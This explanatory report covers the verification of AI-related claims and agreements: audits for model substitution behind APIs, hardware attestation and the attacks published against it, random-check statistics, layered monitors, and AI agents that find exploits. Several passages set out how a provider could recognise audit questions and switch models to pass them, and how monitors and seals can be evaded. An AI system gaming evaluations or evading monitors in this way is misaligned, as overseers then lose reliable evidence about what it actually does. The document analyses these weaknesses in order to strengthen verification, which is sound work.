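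Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test with partial substitution in mind. For each prompt, the auditor gets one answer from the service and 100 from a genuine copy of the model. The auditor scores each answer by how unlikely its words are under the genuine model, then ranks the service's answer among the 100 others. If the service is running the genuine model, its ranks over many prompts will be spread evenly. Bunching suggests that the service differs from the genuine copy. The test needs only one query to the service per prompt and can use ordinary questions, so a provider should find it hard to recognise.

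Zhu and colleagues varied the share of answers that came from the substitute between 0% and 100% and averaged the detection rate over the whole range, at a 5% false-alarm rate:

| Substitute | Rank-based test | Equality testing |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral 7B, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
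| Mistral 7B, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |

The rank-based test did better on the 4-bit versions, but neither test could reliably detect the 8-bit ones. A provider would also choose how often to substitute, and at low rates detection is well below these averages. The defence against this is partly that a provider who rarely substitutes saves little money. Zhu and colleagues say they did not test a provider who knows their method. Such a provider could use the real model only for prompts where the substitute's answers would stand out.

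More recent work focuses on low substitution rates. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, looks for individual answers that the claimed model would be very unlikely to give, and reports better results than versions of the two tests above. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) estimates how many queries an audit needs, so the auditor can tell in advance which substitution rates are too low to detect.

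Better statistics don't help if the provider can recognise the audit. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) explains why any fixed list of questions eventually fails. The provider can use the real model to answer questions on the list and a substitute to answer all others. It can simply look up questions on a public list, while a secret list works until it leaks or the provider works it out from repeated use. Writing new questions each time stops the provider from preparing answers, but the provider may still notice that they look like test questions. Volkswagen's cars similarly passed laboratory emissions tests because their software detected the test conditions.

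### Honest providers who change their settings

Identity tests can also wrongly accuse honest services, because providers may legitimately change a model's instructions or switch off its step-by-step reasoning. *CertClaim* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tried six existing audits on AI coding services that really were running the claimed model. All six wrongly accused some of them, and equality testing and the rank-based test rejected every service that had switched reasoning off. The audits' false-alarm rate had been measured on a single standard configuration, so it was a static estimate, like the detection rate.

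Loosening the tests didn't work, because some permitted changes to settings altered the model's behaviour more than swapping in a modified version did. When Lu and colleagues set the tolerance just wide enough to accept every honest service, the tests missed all three modified versions in the study and caught only 26% of substitutes overall.

Lu and colleagues' own method starts with a list of the provider's permitted configurations, made in advance. The auditor collects several kinds of evidence and rejects the provider's claim if no single configuration on the list explains all of it. Lu and colleagues report that the method kept false accusations within the 5% limit in every setting, separated substitutes from honest services almost perfectly, and withstood a provider who diverted some sessions to a substitute. They ran the adaptive tests themselves, and no one else has yet attacked the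 method. A cheating provider can also learn from the list what it has to imitate.

### Signatures from the chip

Secure hardware avoids most of these problems because it can certify every answer, so the provider gains nothing by spotting an audit. Cai and colleagues found that secure hardware reduced a server's output by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests.

The method depends on secure boot and confidential computing. Secure boot lets a chip start only with approved system software. That software can then sign a statement, or attestation, of which code and data produced a result, using a secret key that the chip's owner cannot read. Confidential computing runs the program in a protected area where no one can see or alter its data.

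The probability that an attestation check detects a false claim is close to either one or zero. While the key and the approved software are safe, a false claim has no valid signature, and the verifier will catch it. If a cheater gets the key or takes over the software, a false claim will have a valid signature too, and how the cheater disguises the work hardly matters.

Suppose a verifier thinks there is a 20% chance that the cheater has found a way to break the chip. The detection probability is then about 80%, but the layer would catch either all of the cheater's violations or none of them, not eight out of ten. A static test can't distinguish these two cases, because a thousand ordinary violations would all fail the signature check and the layer would score 100% in both. To get evidence about which case holds, someone has to try to break the chip.

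Attempts to defeat hardware security features have often succeeded, and Baker and colleagues call the features' track record "mixed at best". In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high-level certification. Apple, SpaceX and NVIDIA have had secure boot failures. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and related technologies. There has been some progress. iPhone owners could easily get round secure boot in the early 2010s, but the publicly known methods now work only on phones that haven't been updated for years.

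Part of the reason is that chip companies rarely hire the leading outside research laboratories to attack their designs, as hardware security specialists told Baker and colleagues. Security features can also slow a chip down or delay its release.

Manufacturers also often assume that nobody will tamper with the machine. In 2025, university researchers published several physical attacks on confidential computing, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that required access to the server and less than $1,000 of equipment. TEE.fail recovered signing keys from Intel and AMD server processors, which would let an attacker pass off an unprotected machine as a protected one. Intel and AMD replied that their products are not meant to withstand such attacks. That may be acceptable for a customer who rents computers from a reputable cloud company, but under an agreement between rival states, the suspected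 cheater owns the building and has the chips to itself between inspections.

Baker and colleagues suggest using cameras, tamper-evident enclosures and random inspections. Attestation would then rely partly on seals, which have the weaknesses that Johnston's teams found. Baker and colleagues also warn that hardware flaws usually can't be repaired after manufacture. Replacing four million NVIDIA H100 chips at $30,000 each, for example, would cost $120 billion.

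## Worst-case estimates for one layer and for several

A government deciding how far to rely on chip signatures, or any other layer, needs a range for the worst-case detection probability. An adaptive test gives the upper bound, but the lower bound has to come from a proof or a physical constraint.

### Upper and lower limits

If testers find a strategy that the layer catches 30% of the time, the worst-case detection probability *m* is at most 0.30. More searching can only lower this limit.

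Testers estimate the 30% from a limited number of trials, so the upper limit has sampling error. Suppose they run their best evasion 20 times and the layer misses it every time. If the layer's true probability of detecting this evasion is *d*, the chance of 20 misses is (1 − *d*)²⁰, which falls below 5% once *d* exceeds 0.14. The testers can say with 95% confidence that *m* is at most 0.14.

Choosing the lowest of many results introduces another error, which makes the layer look worse than it is. Suppose the testers try 20 strategies ten times each, and the layer's true detection rate is 80% for each strategy. In about 92% of such tests, at least one strategy will have a measured detection rate of 60% or less by chance. The testers should therefore use one set of trials to pick the weakest strategy and a fresh set to measure it.

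A lower limit requires a reason why no permitted strategy, including those nobody has thought of, can do better for the cheater. A mathematical proof can provide that reason, and so can a physical constraint, like the energy calculation that capped how much computing an operator could hide from a power meter by any method. Both hold only while their assumptions do, and without either one the lower limit is zero.

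### How to state an estimate

A single number leaves out most of what a government needs to know. For an imaginary power monitor, a usable statement might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Worst-case detection probability | Between 0 and 0.14, at 95% confidence |
| Basis of the upper limit | 20 fresh trials of the best evasion found, all missed |
| Basis of the lower limit | None |
| False-alarm rate | 1% of one-hour recordings of permitted work |
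| Testers' knowledge | The full design and a working copy |
| Testers' budget | Six people for three months and 2,000 chip-hours |
| Evasions excluded | Any that more than triple the training time |
| Last to move | The testers; nobody has changed the monitor since |

The last row can invalidate the first, because 0.14 is no longer an upper limit if the designers repair the monitor after the test. The repaired version may catch that evasion every time, so its detection probability could be anywhere between 0 and 1 until somebody attacks it.

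A range of 0 to 0.14 is informative even though its lower end is zero, because it shows that the layer alone can't deter a capable cheater. A range of 0 to 0.9 is much less informative, because a reader has to judge whether the testers had a large enough budget to find the strategies that a state would find.

Held-out-strategy tests give neither a lower nor an upper limit on worst-case detection probability. Rahman and Tajdari report that their chip monitor averages 92.2% over all twenty types of evasion and 95.2% without the two white-box types. These averages are not lower limits, because a cheater may invent an evasion that is harder to detect than any of the twenty. Even the lowest single result is not quite an upper limit, because it comes from a monitor that was not trained on that evasion, whereas a verifier would deploy one trained on all twenty.

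A held-out test is still useful for comparing designs. It estimates how well a detector will cope with a new evasion from someone who hasn't studied the detector, and it identifies the evasions that the detector recognises only after seeing examples. Adaptive testers could start with those. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* is much more pessimistic about the monitor's worst case than the held-out averages are. It argues that if an operator can disguise training within a recording that is mostly inference, and will accept slower training, "no amount of classifier hardening can detect it". Nobody has proved this claim about what a cheater could do, but a high held-out average doesn't refute it.

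### Random checks

Random inspection can provide a real lower limit, because its success need not depend on recognising the cheater's method. Suppose an operator has filed a large number of records about the work its chips did, and a fraction *f* of them are false. The verifier picks *n* records at random and examines each closely enough to expose any false one. The chance of finding at least one is

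*P* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

The cheater can choose which records to falsify, but all sets of the same size are equally likely to escape detection, so knowing the method doesn't help. The total number of records doesn't matter either, as long as it is much larger than *n*.

| Share of records that are false | Detection with 60 checks | Detection with 3,200 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | Over 99.9% |
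| 1% | 45% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 96% |
| 0.01% | 0.6% | 27% |

A verifier who makes 60 random checks could truthfully claim a 95% chance of detection if 5% of the records are false, but a cheater who knew this would keep the false records well below 5%. The verifier therefore must decide the smallest violation that matters before choosing the number of checks. For AI, that may be a very small share of the work, since 0.1% of a year's work on a cluster of 100,000 chips equals 100 chips running all year. The verifier should also sample in proportion to chip-hours, because a cheater could otherwise put an entire training run into one record and face the same risk as for a single false chatbot reply.

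According to Krieger and Burr, in *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, the International Atomic Energy Agency measures inspection performance by the chance of finding at least one defective item when there are enough of them to yield a significant quantity of nuclear material. Geist (2017), in *IAEA Sampling Plan*, gives the example of a power plant with 100 fuel assemblies, each containing 5.2 kilograms of uranium-235. For this low-enriched fuel, a significant quantity is 75 kilograms, so a state would have to replace at least 15 assemblies with dummies to obtain it. The agency requires a 50% detection probability for such material, which five random checks are enough to meet. It requires 90% for plutonium and highly enriched uranium, which are easier to turn into a bomb.

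A state might avoid dummies and take a little from every item instead. At a plant with 200 items of five kilograms each, taking 7.5% of each item would yield the same 75 kilograms. An inspector who checked only whether nuclear material was present would find it in every item and miss the theft. At plants that handle material in bulk, the agency therefore mixes three kinds of measurement. In Geist's example for 200 items, its software prescribes six rough checks, three closer ones and one very precise one. A single precise check is effective against small thefts from every item, because any item the inspector picks will be short. The plan thus allows for a cheater who chooses the method after seeing the instruments.

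Inspectors can also use the formula to interpret a series of checks that found nothing. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, considers a verifier who reruns a random selection of an AI agent's tasks and compares the results. If all *n* checks pass, the verifier can be 99% confident that the share of tasks on which the agent would fail the check is at most

1 − 0.01^(1/*n*).

That is about 9% after 50 checks and 0.9% after 500. Getting it down to 0.1% would take about 4,600 checks. The result holds only if the checks are independent draws from the agent's actual work, so it fails if the provider can recognise an audit.

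### What random checks assume

The sampling formula has four main assumptions: the records are complete, the operator can't change them after learning which ones the verifier has picked, the operator can't predict the selection, and checking a false record exposes it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes a device meant to secure the first two. It would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world and send the verifier a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. The operator would keep the data and, if the verifier later asked for some of it, would have to produce data that match the hash. The figure of 3,200 checks comes from this proposal.

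An operator might try to get the results of secret work past the device by hiding them in the exact timing of the traffic, or in parts of a message's address label that are normally arbitrary. The device therefore re-times the traffic and overwrites those parts with random numbers that the two sides generate together. It can't remove messages hidden in the text of users' prompts. Cankaya and colleagues also leave to others the two large jobs of watching the building to make sure no traffic bypasses the device and replaying the selected work to see whether it matches the records.

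The replay is where an adaptive cheater is likely to concentrate. If a check exposes a false record only with probability *d*, the formula becomes

*P* = 1 − (1 − *fd*)ⁿ.

If *d* is 0.1 and 0.1% of the records are false, the 3,200 checks have only a 27% chance of catching at least one false record, down from 96%. Even that estimate assumes that each false record has an independent chance of escaping detection. If the cheater has a forgery that always passes, *d* is zero and more checks do not help. Random selection makes it likely that the verifier will examine a false record, but someone still has to establish how often the examination would reveal that it is false.

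### Spot checks within a single answer

Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, use random checks to test whether a server ran the right model. A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron's value depends on the values in the layer before it and on the model's parameters. The protocol has four steps:

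1. The server sends its answer, along with a code that commits it to the value of every neuron.
2. The client picks a random neuron in the final layer and asks for its value and the values that feed into it.
3. Using the genuine model's parameters, the client checks that these values are consistent.
4. The client picks one of the feeding neurons at random and repeats the check, layer by layer, until it reaches the original question.

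The client needs to follow a whole path because the values in two models may differ noticeably only in the later layers. A single check in an early layer would often miss the substitution. For a language model with seven billion parameters, the server took 5.8 milliseconds to commit to the values, while a full cryptographic proof took 388 seconds.

The strength of the evidence depends on what the cheater may do:

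| What the cheater may do | Result |
|---|---|
| Run a different model and report its true internal values | The test never missed |
| Run a different model and forge the internal values | Two methods of forgery failed |
| Give any answer with any internal values | One further method failed, but a single path can't guarantee detection above 1/*N* |

For the first row, Anchuri and colleagues compared two image classifiers along 176,100 random paths and two versions of the language model Llama 2 on 25 pieces of text. They also prove that the test works if two conditions hold. Models that give clearly different answers must have clearly different internal values, and the random path must be good at finding the difference. But they established both conditions through experiments on the models they tested, so the resulting lower limit depends partly on a static test. A cheater could look for a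 substitute model that breaks one of the conditions.

The forgery attempts covered millions of paths, and none succeeded. This is encouraging but does not establish a worst-case bound, and Anchuri and colleagues say that stronger attacks may exist.

The figure in the last row is for a cheater who changes the value of one neuron in a layer of *N* neurons, then calculates everything after it correctly from the changed value. Only a check on that neuron will reveal the change, and a random path reaches it with probability 1/*N*. The main layers in the Llama model have 4,096 neurons, so this probability is about 0.02%. The client would need about 12,300 independent paths to have a 95% chance of finding the change. At 3.4 megabytes of proof per path, with no overlap between paths, the proofs would take up about three times as much space as the model.

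It is not clear how much a cheater could achieve by changing one neuron. Anchuri and colleagues think the limit matters little for a provider who only wants to substitute a cheaper model, and that provider would also be tested again on every query. They consider protection against an arbitrary cheater an open problem for language models. A verifier could reasonably use the method to audit a commercial service but give it little weight against a state that wants to alter a few important answers.

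### Certified robustness

Machine learning researchers have also tried to prove lower limits for image classifiers. A certified classifier comes with a proof that, for a given image, no alteration below a stated size will change the label. The proof covers every attack within that limit, including ones that nobody has invented yet.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that these certificates don't yet make a system secure. Among other problems, they say that practitioners have no clear criteria for judging a certification scheme and that users may expect more from a "guaranteed" result than it delivers. Often the proof assumes a narrower threat model than users expect. For example, a certificate for a power monitor might prove that small changes to a recording can't change its classification from "training" to "inference". It would not cover an operator who reorganises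 the whole job, producing a very different recording. The verifier would have to show that every affordable way of disguising training stays within the certified limit, which may be harder than obtaining the certificate.

### Combining two layers

Since proofs are scarce, a verifier will probably want several layers. Suppose that a power monitor catches 90% of violations in a static test and a network tap catches 80%. A violation escapes only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the chance of that is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02, so together the layers catch 98%. (The false alarms also add up: if each layer wrongly flags 1% of permitted work, the two together flag almost 2%.)

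Now suppose adaptive tests find evasions that reduce the monitor's detection rate to 0.2 and the tap's to 0.1. The combined rate depends on whether the cheater can use both evasions at once:

| Cheater's strategy | Monitor | Tap | Combined, if misses are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No evasion | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| Evade both with one strategy | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Evade only the monitor | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.84 |
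| Evade only the tap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.91 |

If one strategy evades both layers, the combined detection rate is 0.28. If the two evasions are incompatible, and each leaves the other layer at its static rate, the cheater will evade the monitor and face a combined rate of 0.84. The evasions might be incompatible if the only way to disguise each chip's power draw were to spread the training over more chips, since that would create more traffic for the tap to detect. Testing each layer separately would give the same 0.2 and 0.1 in both cases, so only a joint test can distinguish a fairly strong pair from a weak one.

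There may also be compromises. A strategy that reduces the monitor to 0.5 and the tap to 0.4 doesn't look impressive against either, but it lowers the combined rate to 0.70, which is better for the cheater than 0.84. Testers should therefore search for the strategy *s* that minimises

*D*(*s*) = 1 − [1 − *d*₁(*s*)][1 − *d*₂(*s*)],

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two layers' detection probabilities. A team that tries only to beat the monitor, or only to beat the tap, could easily overlook the compromise.

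### When layers miss the same violations

The formula for *D*(*s*) still assumes that, for a given strategy, the two layers miss violations independently. If they tend to miss the same violations, the combined rate is lower. In the worst case, the tap catches only violations that the monitor also catches, and the combined rate falls from 0.28 to 0.20. The static rate could similarly fall from 0.98 to 0.90, so that five times as many violations escape.

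A shared weakness can limit the combined detection rate, however many layers there are. Suppose the monitor and the tap are both in sealed cases, and there is a 15% chance that the cheater can open the cases unnoticed and disable both devices. Even with no other evasion, the combined rate is then 0.85 × 0.98, or about 0.83. Adding more devices behind the same kind of seal cannot raise it above 0.85, so improving the seal would help more than adding a third sensor. In the language-model tests, too, stacking several detectors failed to stop the attacks.

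Baker and colleagues describe their six layers as largely independent, but some share weaknesses. Whistleblower programmes and interviews both depend on people who know about the violation, so a small and loyal team would weaken both. The overlap is less obvious for the on-chip layer. Baker and colleagues suggest countering secret data centres with chips that refuse to do forbidden work, but the verifier would first have to find the factories that make AI chips, and perhaps the older clusters built without the feature. That search would probably depend on satellite images, intelligence and other non-technical methods, so Baker and colleagues count the chips as only partly redundant with the other ways of finding hidden clusters.

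### The weakest subgoal

More layers help only if they cover the violation the cheater chooses. Baker and colleagues divide verification into four subgoals: accurate declarations, compliance with the rules, no undeclared work on known clusters, and no hidden clusters. Several layers may contribute to each subgoal, and their detection probabilities combine as above. But a cheater needs to defeat only one subgoal and will choose the one where detection is least likely. Baker and colleagues conclude that the whole regime's detection probability is approximately that of its weakest subgoal.

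For example, suppose the combined rates for the four subgoals are 0.95, 0.90, 0.84 and 0.50, with the lowest rate for hidden clusters. The regime's rate is then about 0.50. Raising the first rate to 0.99 would not change the regime's rate, while raising the last to 0.80 would increase it to 0.80. A government with a fixed budget should therefore spend it on the subgoal with the lowest detection rate after adversaries adapt, which may not be the one with the lowest static score.

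Baker and colleagues give two exceptions. The first is that practical considerations, such as expense, may lead the cheater to accept a greater risk of detection. For example, the cheater might prefer to misuse a known data centre because a secret one is expensive. In the earlier payoff example, success was worth 10 and getting caught was worth −10. A cheater determined to go ahead would spend up to 6.8 more to face a detection probability of 0.50 instead of 0.84. If a secret data centre costs over 6.8 more than misusing a known one, the cheater will use the known one, and the regime will do better than its weakest subgoal suggests.

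The second exception is a cheater who spreads a violation over several subgoals. This can make detection more or less likely, depending on the separate probabilities and how strongly they are correlated. Each extra violation is another chance to get caught, but each may also be too small to notice. If a verifier ignores any discrepancy of less than 1,000 chips, a cheater could use 900 undeclared chips in a hidden cluster and divert 900 more in a known one. Baker and colleagues suggest adding a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each part at half the threshold for the whole. In a system of random checks, however, halving the threshold roughly doubles the number of checks needed.

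### Paths into a nuclear site

People who protect nuclear sites have long used the same reasoning. The International Training Course's *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (2007), from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, conservatively defines a site's overall effectiveness as its effectiveness along the attackers' best path. Analysts begin with a diagram of the areas around a target, the barriers between them, and every way through each barrier. The simplified site in the International Training Course's *Adversary Sequence Diagram (ASD) Model* has six barriers with one to three ways through each, which gives 72 paths in. A thief also has to get out, so there are 5,184 round trips. Software calculates the chance of stopping an attack in time on each path and ranks the paths from most to least vulnerable.

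Detection counts only if it comes early enough for guards to arrive before the attacker finishes. Suppose a path has three sensors with detection probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9, and an attacker needs another twelve minutes to finish after reaching the first, eight after the second and three after the third. If guards take five minutes to arrive, an alarm from the third sensor is too late. The chance of a timely alarm is therefore 1 − (0.5 × 0.4) = 0.80, although the chance that at least one of the three sensors detects the attacker is 0.98. Analysts multiply the 0.80 by the chance that the guards win the fight. If that is 0.9, the path's effectiveness is 0.72.

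An AI verifier should make a similar distinction. Stored sensor readings may reveal a forbidden training run years later, which could support a penalty and so help deter the violation, but they can't stop a state from finishing the model and using it in the meantime. An estimate of worst-case detection should therefore include a deadline, and the weakest path may depend on that deadline.

Path analysis finds the minimum only among the paths on the diagram, using the detection probabilities analysts enter. If those probabilities come from static tests, the result will be too high, however thorough the search. The course teaches analysts to use figures from the site itself and adds a separate exercise in which experts look for ways to defeat particular sensors, divert guards or get help from an insider. The experts then judge the attack as a whole, because an attacker who defeats one sensor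 may still fail at the next barrier.

This kind of analysis requires agreement on who the attackers are. US nuclear regulators use a "design basis threat", a standard description of the attackers' number and likely characteristics. In *Advancing Nuclear Security*, Pickrell, Abdelhaq and colleagues (2025) propose giving power plants the option of meeting the rules by keeping their calculated effectiveness against that threat above a fixed minimum. Operators currently may not reduce the effectiveness of their security plans, so a voluntary improvement can become a permanent obligation, and some operators hesitate to make one. In June 2025, a contractor tested part of the method by simulating attacks on the Monticello nuclear plant.

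The proposed minimum is a standard for plants to meet, and it would be a proven lower limit only if the calculation covered everything the specified attackers could do. But every plant has to be assessed against the same attackers, so an operator can't improve its score by assuming weaker ones. AI verification still lacks this advantage.

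## Arguments against planning for the worst case

Even if every site plans for the same attackers, someone must still decide how capable those attackers should be. Many cheaters will do less than a worst-case estimate assumes, and a verifier who plans only for the most capable cheaters may waste money or reject something useful.

### Attackers who use simple methods

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice use simple tactics. (Researchers use gradients to calculate which pixel changes will fool a classifier.) They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved adversarial examples. They also obtained data from a security company's detector of phishing pages, which are fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022, the detector gave uncertain results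 for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most of these were unlike anything in its training data, and a small sample of the rest used tricks known for decades.

Apruzzese and colleagues also looked at a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible. The first- and third-placed teams needed 320 and 608 queries, and both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Defenders should therefore deal first with attacks that are likely and take little effort. A defence that works only against poorly informed attackers still has value, because they are more common than well-informed ones.

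Researchers usually assume that the attacker gets a random image and may change it only imperceptibly. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), Gilmer, Adams and colleagues report that they could not find a convincing real case in which the change had to be imperceptible. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and always works.

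This is good evidence against one style of attack, but weaker evidence against adaptive cheaters. An adaptive cheater would knock over the sign, since that is the easiest method and the test left it out. Gilmer and colleagues also describe people who illegally stream boxing matches and get past copyright filters by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers don't mind, so these attackers have more freedom than the researchers' rules allow.

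The phishing data also have a gap, because they cover only pages that the detector classified with low confidence. If the detector confidently labeled a phishing page safe, that page never entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet prove that real attackers don't compute gradients.

Attackers may not need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could follow much the same strategy without them by trying random changes and keeping the best.

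Criminals who run phishing pages also have less at stake than a state breaking an AI agreement. They can replace a blocked page within the hour, so careful preparation is rarely worthwhile. The state would probably break the agreement once, on a large scale, after years of preparation by paid staff.

### AI systems that search for weaknesses

Skilled labour has been a large part of the cost of a tailored attack, and AI is reducing that cost. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic used one of its models to look for flaws in software. About a thousand runs, costing less than $20,000 in total, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and produced several dozen other findings. The run that found the old flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which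 run would find it.

Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working attack by morning. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that the model also cut the time needed to exploit newly disclosed flaws from weeks to hours. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) found that AI is measurably changing how fast people discover and exploit flaws.

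Attacking machine-learning defences is closer to evading a monitor. *AutoAdvExBench* tested whether AI agents could break published defences against adversarial examples. The best combination of agents broke 37% of the real defences and 87% of a set of simplified ones. Claude Sonnet 3.5 broke 13% of the real defences, and the later Claude Opus 4 broke 30%. Much stronger models have since replaced both. In *Claudini* (2026), AI agents with access to more than 30 earlier attack methods devised new ones that outperformed them.

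Evading a chip monitor may be harder to automate than finding software flaws. An AI agent looking for software flaws often gets immediate feedback because the program crashes, and it can test a thousand copies of the program at once. Each attempt to evade a chip monitor ties up real chips. The verifier can use the same AI tools, and Carlini, Cheng and colleagues expect these tools to favour defenders in the long run. That advantage may take longer to arrive for sensors in sealed cases than for software that its makers can update overnight.

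An experiment could show how much this matters. Testers would give AI agents a working copy of a chip monitor and record the best evasion they found at each of several fixed budgets. If a few thousand dollars bought an evasion as good as a skilled team's, the verifier should expect even a medium-sized company to be adaptive. If agents with large budgets found nothing useful, static test results would deserve more weight for such companies, though not necessarily for states. Past violations are less informative, because the cheaters who got caught were probably the worst prepared.

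### Few chances to practise

Even a capable cheater may be unable to practise on the system it needs to evade. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a query the system flags is worse for attackers than one it doesn't, because it can lead to extra checks or a suspended account. They found that existing attacks trigger large numbers of flags. Their redesigned attacks triggered 1.5 to 7.3 times fewer, in some cases by making far more queries overall.

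For a state under inspection, even the largest of those reductions would not be enough. An attack that used to set off 1,000 alarms would still set off about 137, and one might be enough to bring inspectors. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes a similar argument about the detectors companies use to spot intruders on their networks. It argues that the usual research attacks are impractical because outsiders can't see inside these detectors or send them trial queries.

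A long violation has to go undetected every day. If a monitor had a 5% chance of catching a hidden training run on any one day, and the days were independent, it would catch a 90-day run 99% of the time.

The main reply is that an attacker can practise on a copy of the system. Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, measured how well this works using nine attacks and 181 image classifiers. In their tests, the attacker prepares each image on a substitute classifier and submits it to the real one only once, so the attacker gets no feedback from the real one while preparing the image.

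On small colour photographs, classifiers with a defence mislabelled 12.3% of unaltered images. The best attack rehearsed on an undefended substitute classifier raised this by 4.6 percentage points, while the best one rehearsed on a defended substitute raised it by 17.2. The substitute did not need the same defence as the target, and its robustness made little difference. So an attacker who knows roughly what kind of defence to expect can cause almost four times as many additional errors on the first attempt. But rehearsal has limits, since the classifiers still labelled about 70% of the images correctly under the stronger attack.

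A data-centre operator who rehearses without the verifier's threshold or classifier could disguise the work more heavily than seems necessary, until it fools every substitute by a wide margin. The extra disguise would probably slow the training further, so the verifier's secrecy hinders evasion even when it doesn't prevent it.

The 99% figure for the 90-day run is also too high if the days aren't independent. An evasion that the monitor misses on the first day will often work on the ninetieth for the same reason.

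To measure the value of denying practice, a verifier could have several teams prepare evasions on a copy of the detector with a different threshold and a separately trained classifier, then give each team a single attempt on the real unit. Other teams would get unlimited attempts on the real unit. If the single attempts failed much more often, the verifier could justify a higher estimate of detection probability for cheaters who can't practise on the real unit.

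### When secrecy is a legitimate part of a defence

Kerckhoffs's principle allows secrets that are easy to replace, and there is some evidence on how much other secrets help a defender. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much an attacker gains from learning only whether the classifier has a defence. This knowledge raised the error rate by 0.02 to 1.04 percentage points in 11 of 18 combinations of attack and image collection, and made no difference in the other seven. The gains are tiny, partly because an attacker can usually guess that there is a defence. Hiding a threshold or a sensor might help more, but their experiment didn't test that.

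Hiding the alarms themselves may be more useful. Tsingenopoulos and colleagues studied defences that look for suspicious series of queries. Their own defence doesn't depend on rejecting queries openly, and it fully withstood a published attack that adapts after each rejection. However, they also built attacks that adapt without seeing rejections, and concluded that attackers would get past any such defence unless it kept adapting too. Facebook's spam filter, as Apruzzese and colleagues describe it, similarly makes it hard for a spammer to work out what went wrong, because it combines several layers and responds after a delay.

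In verification, secrets differ in how easily a cheater could learn them and how quickly the verifier could replace them:

| Secret | How a cheater might learn it | Replacing it | How far to rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which records or sites the verifier will check next | A leak | Immediate | Fully, if the choice is random |
| Whether a reading set off an alarm | From the questions or visits that follow | Each alarm is a new secret | To slow down practice |
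| The alarm threshold | From which permitted jobs lead to questions | Easy, but changes the false-alarm rate | A little |
| The trained classifier | By theft, or by building a substitute | Retraining, which may leave the same weaknesses | A little |
| A hidden sensor | By searching the building | Slow and expensive | As a bonus only |

Hidden sensors are the most tempting measure to keep secret and the hardest to justify, because an inspected state that found an undeclared device might suspect spying and leave the agreement. Secret tests also make accusations harder to prove, because the accused state can reasonably ask how the alarm works. A small panel that both sides trust could examine the method privately.

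Secrecy is a legitimate addition if the layer would still be worth having after the secret got out. A verifier could check this by giving two worst-case estimates of detection probability, one with the secret intact and one with it lost. If the first is 0.7 and the second is 0.1, the government knows that it is mostly relying on the secret.

### Stored evidence and the last move

A cheater can't study a monitor that hasn't been built yet. Gilmer and colleagues note that when the attacker has to go first, defenders have a large advantage because they can collect examples of the attack and train a new detector on them. For example, Rahman and Tajdari's chip monitor recognised all twenty of the evasions it was retrained on.

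The International Olympic Committee (IOC) keeps athletes' samples for years and re-tests some of them as laboratory methods improve. It selected 1,053 of the roughly 4,800 samples from the 2008 Games in Beijing for re-testing. Early rounds, in 2009 for Beijing and 2015 for London, led to sanctions against only six athletes, according to an IOC (2017) fact sheet.

Later rounds found many more. The International Testing Agency's *Re-Analysis Program Olympic Games London 2012* (2022) gives the final results for London:

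| London 2012 re-analysis | Number |
|---|---|
| Samples re-analysed | 2,727 |
| Doping violations found | 73 |
| Medals withdrawn | 31 |
| Medals reallocated | 46 |

Most of the violations involved anabolic steroids, which laboratories found with a test, unavailable in 2012, for long-lasting traces. Information from an investigation into Russian doping also helped, and the IOC then ordered the re-analysis of another 138 London samples from 111 athletes.

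The 73 violations don't measure how common doping was, because the testers chose samples by risk and nobody knows how many violations the new test also missed. How much re-testing deters doping is also unclear. The rules in 2012 already allowed eight years for re-testing, and these athletes took the risk anyway. Others may have been deterred, but they don't appear in the figures.

AI verifiers could store several kinds of evidence. At two bytes per reading, recordings from Rahman and Tajdari's monitor would take up about 0.6 gigabytes per chip per year. For 100,000 chips, the total would be 57 terabytes per year, which is easily affordable. Gargiulo and Kulp's much faster current probe would produce 1.7 terabytes per chip per day, so the verifier would have to keep only short recordings from random times.

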